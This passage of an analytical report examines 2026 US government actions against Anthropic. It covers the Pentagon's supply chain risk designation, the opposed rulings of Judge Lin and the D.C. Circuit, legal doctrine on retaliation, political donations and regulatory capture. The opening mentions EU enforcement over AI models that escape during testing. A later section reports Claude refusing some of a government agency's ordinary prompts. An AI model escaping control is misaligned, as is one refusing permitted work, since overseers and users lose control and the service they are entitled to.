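The Commission's legal authority is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, since the law exempts research. Like the Commerce Department in June, the Commission may be stretching a law to cover something its drafters did not foresee, and it is doing so with two companies at once.

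### What a handful of companies can show

There are only about five leading American AI developers, which limits what any comparison of how they were treated can show. Researchers who study political donations can compare hundreds of firms.

Suppose officials dislike one of the five companies but choose which one to restrict for unrelated reasons, with each equally likely. They would still restrict the disliked company with probability 1/5, or 0.2. A single restriction therefore could not reach the 0.05 level that many researchers require for statistical significance, even if the other four companies were identical to the disliked one in every relevant way.

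The Pentagon and the Commerce Department each targeted Anthropic in 2026. If they had chosen independently and at random, the chance that both would pick Anthropic would have been 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This figure applies only if the observer had identified Anthropic as the disliked company before the Pentagon's choice. An observer who learned of the hostility from the Pentagon dispute can count only the Commerce Department's choice, which had a probability of 0.2.

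The choices were probably not independent either. Anthropic had an unusually capable cyber model and an unusually large role in classified military work, so agencies concerned about either risk had reason to look at it first. The Pentagon dispute may also have made Commerce officials trust the company less. The invented figures below illustrate how much this dependence matters. They assume that hostile officials would pick Anthropic with probability 0.9 each time, or 0.81 for both.

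| If officials have no grudge | Chance that both pick Anthropic | Likelihood ratio in favour of favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Both choices are random and independent | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 20 |
| The first choice raises the chance of the second to 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 6.8 |
| Anthropic's technology makes each choice likely | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1.3 |

The same two events can thus be strong evidence or almost none. The middle row is also disputable, because distrust left over from a political quarrel is arguably a form of the hostility the calculation is used to detect.

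The restriction on OpenAI makes it even less surprising that Anthropic was restricted. If officials chose two of five developers at random, the chance that Anthropic would be one of them is 0.4. Anyone arguing for favouritism from the June events therefore has to rely on the harsher treatment Anthropic received, not on the fact that it was restricted.

### Selective prosecution and the class of one

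American courts also look at how similar people were treated, but they require more evidence from a claimant than an ordinary observer would. In United States v. Armstrong (1996), defendants charged with crack cocaine and firearms offences said that federal prosecutors had selected them because they were Black. They offered a list of 24 similar drug cases that their lawyers' office had closed in one year, all with Black defendants. The Supreme Court held that the list was not enough even to obtain the prosecutors' files, because it did not identify anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but did not.

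To win a claim of selective prosecution, a defendant must show both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect. Showing the effect requires identifying similar people who were not prosecuted. Courts otherwise presume that prosecutors acted properly. But the evidence about who was not prosecuted is often in the government's files. An AI developer would have the same problem if it had to show which rivals officials had investigated and privately decided not to pursue.

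In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), Grace Olech asked her village to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. She blamed ill will over an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her case proceed even though she did not claim to belong to a mistreated group. Such a "class of one" claimant must show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so.

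Rational basis is an easy standard for the government to meet, because courts usually accept any plausible reason, including one officials did not give at the time. In the June case, the government could say that Fable 5 was already public, that its underlying model was more capable, or that Anthropic had refused to withdraw it. Any of these would probably defeat a class-of-one claim, even if the real motive was a grudge. A developer's loss in court would therefore not show that officials acted for safety.

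The Court narrowed the doctrine in Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture (2008), which barred class-of-one claims by public employees. The Court reasoned that a traffic officer cannot ticket every speeding driver, so a driver who gets a ticket cannot win just by showing that other speeding drivers did not. The driver could still win by proving that the officer chose whom to ticket on a forbidden ground such as race.

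Officials are also forbidden to retaliate for speech, and the Court has been more flexible about comparators in these cases. In Gonzalez v. Trevino (2024), a Texas councilwoman said that police had arrested her over a misplaced petition because she had criticised the city manager. She could not name anyone who had done the same thing without being arrested, but she offered a survey of a decade of local cases that found no similar charge. The Court held that judges could consider it. Anthropic could likewise point out that no agency had used these powers against a frontier model before. But the Court thought an absence of earlier arrests was the strongest evidence when the law is old and the conduct is not new. The public release of a model like Fable 5 was new, so the lack of earlier cases is much weaker evidence that officials had chosen not to act against others.

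## What officials said, wrote and did: two courts on the Pentagon's designation

A company that alleges retaliation and has no close comparator must rely mostly on what officials said, wrote and did. In its dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, Anthropic had three months of emails, two public orders, a risk memo and sworn statements from the official who wrote the memo. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September, two of three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, found that they had not.

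### The contract talks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. According to Lin's order, the terms for military customers were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

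That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about the issue. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

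The Pentagon thought a private company should have no say over lawful military operations. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had later questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's questions "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Before the designation,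 Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

A commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation, and a supplier that expects a phone call first cannot promise that. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

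Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Newspapers reported on the contract talks, citing people familiar with them, and quoted Hegseth saying his department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

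### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence requires, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. He said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure.

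Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. "This decision is final," he wrote. Agencies began cutting Anthropic off the same day.

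Afterwards, Michael wrote a risk memo, dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on its terms, claimed a role in approving operations, used the talks for publicity, and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

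Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10, in 2010 to protect national security systems from sabotage. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two cases over what was practically one decision. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it had received a notice on 4 March but did not see the determination until 19 March.

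### Judge Lin's four questions

American courts use a burden-shifting test for retaliation. The claimant must first show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government must then show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it lawfully could have.

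On the first question, the government argued that Anthropic had only taken a contract position and had not engaged in speech. Lin disagreed, reasoning that a company can negotiate a contract and comment on a public issue at the same time. She cited Janus v. AFSCME (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining over public employees' benefits as a matter of great public concern. Anthropic had been discussing how far a government should go in using advanced AI, a much larger question than one contract.

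The government did not dispute that its measures would deter speech. The measures threatened to cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and 38 people working at major AI companies told the court that such measures would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI.

Lin looked first at the officials' language to decide whether speech was a substantial motive. Hegseth had complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and he and Trump had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help with a handover. But Trump had complained in the same sentence that the company was forcing the department to obey its terms of service, so he may have meant the contract.

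Michael's memo is better evidence. He complained in it of hostility in the press and wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. An official drafting a legal justification has good reason to leave out such a complaint, so Michael's decision to include it suggests that it mattered to him. The government's best reply is still that he had lost trust in a negotiating partner.

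Lin also relied on timing, since the public orders came a day after Amodei's statement. But that day was also Hegseth's deadline, which he had set before the statement. An official who cared only about the contract would have acted on the same day, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Lin's stronger point was that nobody at the Pentagon had written anything about a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Even this is somewhat ambiguous, because the talks were reaching a deadlock in the same weeks.

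She learned more from how officials acted. They announced the punishment on social media before starting the process the law required. She thought this made little sense unless they wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

The remaining question was whether officials would have acted anyway, as the government claimed. Lin cited two pieces of evidence against that claim. The Pentagon had operated under the same limits for two years, and the government's lawyers had written in a court filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

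This argument counters the lawyers' position but fits the officials' conduct less well. Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused the term, and Michael was still trying to agree a contract the day after Hegseth signed it. Both facts suggest that officials wanted the term, which supports the government's claim that the dispute was about the contract. They do not suggest a fear of sabotage, because a contract gives little protection against a supplier that intends to cheat.

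### Conduct that did not fit a fear of sabotage

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, days before he declared its maker a danger to it. A defender of the Pentagon can argue that these beliefs are compatible, because the more an army depends on a product, the more it should worry about whether it can trust the supplier. But Hegseth was considering running models that a company had supplied against its will, which would be strange if he thought the company might sabotage them.

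Lin gave similar weight to Michael's "very close" email and to the government's later interest in Mythos. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model and gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News reports said that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos. The government gave the court no evidence to explain why it wanted such help from a suspected saboteur.

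The cooperation on Mythos is weaker evidence than the threat to compel supply. It happened weeks after the designation, partly involved other agencies, and concerned a model unusually useful for cyber defence. Officials might have accepted a risk for Mythos that they would not accept for an ordinary chatbot.

The Pentagon also changed its explanation. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it on a classified system, and that the Pentagon tested every new version first. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from future versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than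 any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust in the company.

An official can honestly misunderstand a supplier's technology, especially when writing a memo in a hurry, but one who acted on that misunderstanding should have been willing to reconsider once it was corrected. Hegseth instead reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). He could still have been worried about future versions, though the Pentagon controlled when it would install them.

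The designation also had procedural faults. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead, and said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available but did not discuss any. At a hearing on 30 July, according to Lawfare's live notes, Lin said she had seen no new evidence since March that improved the government's position. In her August order, she concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

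### Measures wider than the danger

The government asked Lin to apply a more lenient standard, named after Pickering v. Board of Education (1968). Courts use it when the government acts as an employer or a customer and needs some control over the people it pays. Lin thought the measures were too broad for that standard to apply. Trump had barred Anthropic from agencies with no role in national security. Hegseth had told military contractors to stop dealing with the company even on civilian work, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute gave him that power. Lin added that Anthropic would also win under the lenient standard.

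A worry that Anthropic might sabotage military systems could explain removing Claude from those systems, but not why a defence contractor's accountants should stop using it. Officials would be much more likely to go that far if they wanted to punish the company, although angry officials who exaggerated their powers could also have had a real worry about sabotage.

Lin contrasted the case with American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump, which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, decided earlier in 2026. As she described it, the president's executive order in that case had a legitimate basis in national security and contained no retaliatory language. The hostile remarks were in talking points released with it, and the Ninth Circuit concluded that he would have issued the order anyway. In Anthropic's case the hostile language was in the orders themselves, and Lin found no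 legitimate security reason for such sweeping bans.

It matters where a hostile remark appears, because a reason in the deciding document is more likely to have affected the decision than one in the publicity for it. But in the union's case, the Ninth Circuit also thought the government had a good independent reason. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the Pentagon had one too, and if that is right, Anthropic's case looks more like the union's.

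### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. In the order of 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao identified "the impetus for the determination" as a refusal by Anthropic, according to the text reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

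Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined him. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority gave the words their ordinary meanings, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. "Manipulate" can mean to control skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to grant. Katsas concluded that Anthropic fell within the definition because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, however good its reasons were, since the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

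Under that definition, the majority found ample evidence of a risk. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had considered similar facts and thought them harmless. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to solve the problem. That was an innocent mishap under the older law, which concerns sabotage, but an innocent refusal can still count as evidence of a risk under the majority's reading of the newer one.

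Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the military would need new versions, and Anthropic would shape each one through training. This is the government's strongest technical argument, because the Pentagon's tests might not reveal every situation in which a new model would refuse an order, and the military could first discover a refusal in combat. The majority also held that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

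The two courts also disagreed about notice. The law normally gives a supplier a chance to respond before it is excluded, but the Pentagon skipped this step, citing urgency. The majority considered any mistake harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had considered the reply and refused to change his mind. In the parallel case, Lin found no evidence of urgency and thought that an earlier exchange might have corrected the misunderstanding about access. Hegseth's refusal is weak evidence of his motive, because he would have refused whether he held a grudge or was unwilling to compromise on the contract.

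The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its advocacy. The sequence of events supports this finding. Hegseth required the term in all AI contracts on 9 January and told Anthropic on 24 February what would happen if it refused. When it refused, he did roughly what he had said he would. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing the Pentagon's business.

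But the D.C. Circuit's summary of this holding described the speech as Anthropic's support for more regulation of AI. Lin's finding was mainly about the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. Officials could have tolerated years of campaigning for regulation and still punished Anthropic for embarrassing them in February. The majority's point about regulation does not rule that out or explain why Michael counted the company's behaviour in the press as a security risk.

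### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread the 2018 law. The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had been open about its limits and written them into its contracts. She warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

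Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, made the related criticism that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" into the 2018 law, when it could have reused "adversary" from an older law if it had wanted to cover only enemies again.

According to CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, Henderson's dissent was entirely about this definition, so the judges split two to one over what counts as a risk. The two judges in the majority found that officials had not retaliated, and Henderson did not need to decide that question.

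### Why the results differ

| | District court (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Section 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or similar subversion | Control that denies a function, whatever the motive |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's public order and the formal designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
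| Later events it relied on | The "very close" email and the work on Mythos | Anthropic's reply to the Pentagon and Hegseth's refusal to reconsider |
| Deference to the Pentagon | Some, but officials needed a concrete reason to suspect sabotage | More, because the case involved a national security judgment |
| Finding on speech | A substantial motive | Not a cause |

The courts agreed on most of the basic facts. Both accepted that Anthropic had refused to drop the same two limits after Hegseth's ultimatum, that Michael's memo gave the main reasons for the designation, and that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech. Neither found that the company had tried to sabotage anything. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", and Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

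The two courts could also both be right, since they applied different statutes. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. An open refusal to allow some uses can be a risk under the 2018 law without being one under the 2010 law.

The two courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile. The same secretary made both designations on the same day after reading the same memo, so he can hardly have been punishing speech with one and ignoring it with the other. But Lin also reviewed the public orders, which may partly explain the difference. Officials may have been determined to remove Claude from military systems once Anthropic refused the contract term, and then added the government-wide ban and the order to contractors because they were angry about the publicity. This doesn't fully reconcile the rulings, because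 Lin found that the formal designation was retaliatory too.

The D.C. Circuit's decision also supports the safety explanation less than a headline about a national security risk suggests. Under the majority's definition, a supplier creates a risk when it openly declines to let the government use a product in some lawful way. This is a practical problem for an army, but it is quite different from the backdoors and mid-war shutdowns in Michael's memo. The court's decision to uphold the designation is therefore evidence that the Pentagon had a real dispute over control of its tools, but only slight evidence that it feared sabotage.

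### The directive of 5 June

The directive that extended the Pentagon's demand to every agency came two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider, so it is weak evidence of why he had designated Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's view was that the government cared about the term itself and would have demanded it from any supplier. Hegseth's instruction of 9 January is better evidence for that view, because he gave it almost two months before the designation.

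If ending the contract is the right response to the next company that insists on limits, as it is under the directive, it is unclear why Anthropic also needed a designation. The government's lawyers told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules could not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. That would be a good reason for a stronger measure, since much of the Pentagon's access to Claude came through other companies. But Michael had not mentioned this risk in his memo, and Lin pointed out that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

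### The appeals

Lin's order set aside the designation under the older law, along with the wider bans. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The government had appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. WIRED expected years of appeals over both rulings, according to Bot Mutiny.

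On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It says an American company now gets less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which normally receive notice before a designation. It also objects that the majority found no evidence of retaliation despite Hegseth's public remarks about Anthropic's "ideology".

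The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. If the judges rehear the case, they could adopt Henderson's reading of the law and cancel the designation without deciding why officials imposed it.

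## Money, personal ties and commercial rivals

The two courts considered whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, and neither had to decide whether money had influenced those officials. Critics outside court have often raised the issue of money, but they tend to treat three different claims as one. **Bribery** is an exchange in which an official agrees to act in return for something of value. **Favouritism** towards donors or allies needs no agreement, and it may be legal. **Regulatory capture** occurs when regulation comes to serve an industry, or one company in it, at the public's expense.

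### Why suspicious patterns are rarely bribery

A federal official who corruptly accepts something of value in return for being influenced in an "official act" can go to prison for up to 15 years. The maximum for accepting a gratuity, a reward for something the official has already done, is two years.

The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for Robert McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia, and narrowed the meaning of "official act". He and his wife had accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from a businessman who wanted the state's universities to study his company's tobacco-based supplement, according to Congressional Digest's *Opinion of the Court in McDonnell v. United States* (2016). To perform an official act, an official must decide or act on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power, according to SCOTUSblog's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), so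 arranging a meeting for a benefactor is not enough.

In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law on corruption in state and local government covers bribes but not gratuities. The defendant was a former mayor of Portage, Indiana, whose city had bought five rubbish trucks for about $1.1 million. The seller later paid him $13,000. He said the payment was for consulting. Federal officials face a separate ban on gratuities, so this decision would not protect anyone at the Pentagon or the Commerce Department.

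Lutnick's letter was plainly an official act, so a prosecutor could easily meet the McDonnell requirement. Proving an exchange would be harder. Nobody has produced evidence that an official received anything for the letter or for the Pentagon's designation. A payment made afterwards could still be a bribe if the official had agreed to it before acting, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in Snyder. But a prosecutor would then have to prove that earlier agreement, which would probably have been made in private.

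Corruption is even harder to prove when the money is a campaign contribution. In McCormick v. United States (1991), an extortion case, the Supreme Court required proof of an explicit promise, since politicians routinely help people who have given them money. Most suspicious patterns consist of a donation and a later benefit with no known promise, which falls well short of this standard. Many real exchanges would also fall short because the participants were careful not to write them down. The absence of a bribery charge is therefore little evidence about motive.

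Officials who favour a supporter often break no law if they did not agree to do so in exchange for the support. Punishing an opponent is legally riskier. In O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake (1996), a towing company said a city had dropped it from a list of contractors because its owner would not support the mayor's campaign. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation.

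### Donations and tariff exemptions

The best evidence that donors get favours comes from large sets of similar decisions. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied one such set from the first Trump administration, which imposed tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018 and let companies ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt a product. USTR said it would consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial strategy.

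Companies filed 52,747 applications. The researchers studied the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies and had complete data. USTR approved 14.6% of these. The researchers measured donations and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so companies could not have been paying for exemptions. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each factor changed the chance of approval, holding constant characteristics such as company size, profitability and industry.

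| Factor | Estimated change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans one standard deviation higher | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats one standard deviation higher | −3.40 points |
| Lobbying spending one standard deviation higher | +2.15 points |
| Substitutes available outside China | −3.3 points |
| Product on a list of China's strategic industries | −67.3 points |

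(A standard deviation measures how widely companies differ from the average.)

The last row shows that one of USTR's stated criteria mattered far more than politics. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 of the 1,022 approvals. The net figure understates the distortion, because the approvals some companies gained partly offset those that others lost.

Companies do not donate at random, so something else might explain the pattern. The researchers left out companies from Republican states and industries that give heavily to Republicans. They also controlled for how many jobs a company provided, and looked separately at cases where companies asked for the same exemption and got different answers. The results for donations held up, but the result for lobbying lost statistical significance in several tests.

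The penalty for giving to Democrats is the strongest evidence of favouritism. A company that lobbies may succeed legitimately, by giving officials useful information, but it is hard to see why donating to the other party would make its information worse.

Fotak and colleagues also looked at exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs and found no link with political spending. The Commerce Department, which later restricted Anthropic, ran that programme. It posted the applications for public comment, and an inspector general oversaw the process. This suggests that scrutiny reduces favouritism, but the comparison is imperfect because the department approved nearly 89% of the applications in the sample, so a well-connected company had less to gain from its connections.

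The researchers acknowledge in a brief for the Cato Institute that their findings cover a single administration. The same president led that administration and the one that restricted Anthropic, so the study is more relevant here than most work on political donations. The study makes favouritism more plausible before anyone looks at the details of the Anthropic cases.

It is much weaker evidence about any one decision. If the estimates are right, an otherwise average company with larger Republican donations had about an 18.5% chance of approval instead of 14.6%. Roughly four in five of the approvals such companies won would therefore have happened anyway, even though the programme showed measurable favouritism.

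### Why nobody can repeat the study for AI

A researcher would need about 1,400 applications from each group of companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 14.6% and 18.5% at the usual 0.05 significance level. The June dispute involves about five developers and one letter, which is too small a sample to detect an effect of this size.

The tariff researchers also had applications on a standard form, a recorded yes or no for each, and stated criteria that they could measure. A study of AI restrictions would need a list of the models that officials considered but did not restrict, and the danger they saw in each. Neither is public. The August 2026 framework could produce such data if officials recorded every review, but it would take many years to accumulate enough cases.

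### AI companies' political money

The AI industry has given large sums to political groups, not all on the same side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give the money to candidates. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are also leading backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and raised about $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election.

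Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman personally. Fotak and colleagues found no evidence that donors to his 2017 inauguration did better with their tariff applications.

All of this is on the record, but it is only an allegation that the money affected how officials treated Anthropic. Gary Marcus made that allegation about the Pentagon dispute, as did Amodei in a staff memo that leaked in March 2026. Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and Brockman had. He later apologised for the memo's tone. The memo is good evidence of what he believed, because he was writing to his own employees, but he had no special knowledge of what officials were thinking.

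The treatment of the three developers in June and July does fit the allegation:

| Developer | Known political money | Capability of its newest model | US action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $20 million to Public First Action, no known gift to Trump's committees | Among the leaders | Order with criminal penalties |
| OpenAI | $25 million to MAGA Inc. from its president and his wife | Apparently slightly behind Anthropic | Request to limit release |
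| SpaceXAI | More than $250 million from Musk for Republicans in 2024 | Somewhat further behind | No restriction reported |

The more a company or its leaders had given to Trump's side, the less capable its newest model was, so an official who cared only about danger could have made the same decisions as one who cared only about donations. Seeing how officials treated a large donor with the most dangerous model would distinguish the two motives. OpenAI came closest to that case, and it was restricted despite $25 million in donations. This is evidence against the claim that donors are exempt, but donors may still get a polite request where others get an order.

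Past donations are also a poor measure of a relationship. Musk gave far more than anyone else in the table and still publicly fell out with Trump in mid-2025.

### Officials' investments and the government's own stakes

It is a crime for most federal officials to take part in a decision that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver. The White House gave David Sacks waivers in 2025 that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some investments in those fields. That November, The New York Times counted 449 AI-related investments that he and his venture capital firm still held. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that his government work had cost him money.

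The waivers are evidence that Sacks had a conflict of interest and disclosed it. They do not show that he gained from the June controls, or what part he played in them beyond defending them publicly. It is also unclear whether the controls served his interests. Owners of AI start-ups might welcome trouble for Anthropic but also worry that the government would use the same power against their own companies.

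The government now has a financial interest in the industry. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Critics objected that the export control statute forbids charging for a licence.

These payments show that this administration has treated an export restriction as something a company can pay to relax. The money went to the Treasury, so it was not graft in the sense of private gain. If officials had demanded a share of Anthropic's revenue in June, that would have been strong evidence that they wanted leverage. But Anthropic's known concessions, such as earlier access to its models, all have at least some connection to safety.

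### The theory of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought companies would usually rather have rules that keep out new competitors than cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. He also recognised that the state sometimes singles out an industry for the state's own purposes.

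Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks and where the railways specialised in long hauls, on which trucks competed less. They also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as a regulator concerned only with protecting the roads would.

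Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The number of stations a truck serves makes no difference to the damage it does to a road. This suggests checking AI regulation for distinctions that make sense only if the aim is to help a competitor.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) explains how private and public motives can support the same rule. Baptists wanted bars closed by law on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same law because they sold illegal alcohol while the bars were shut. Regulators were content because the law was easy to administer. In Yandle's account the Baptists are sincere, so finding that someone profits from an AI restriction does not show that the people worried about danger are pretending.

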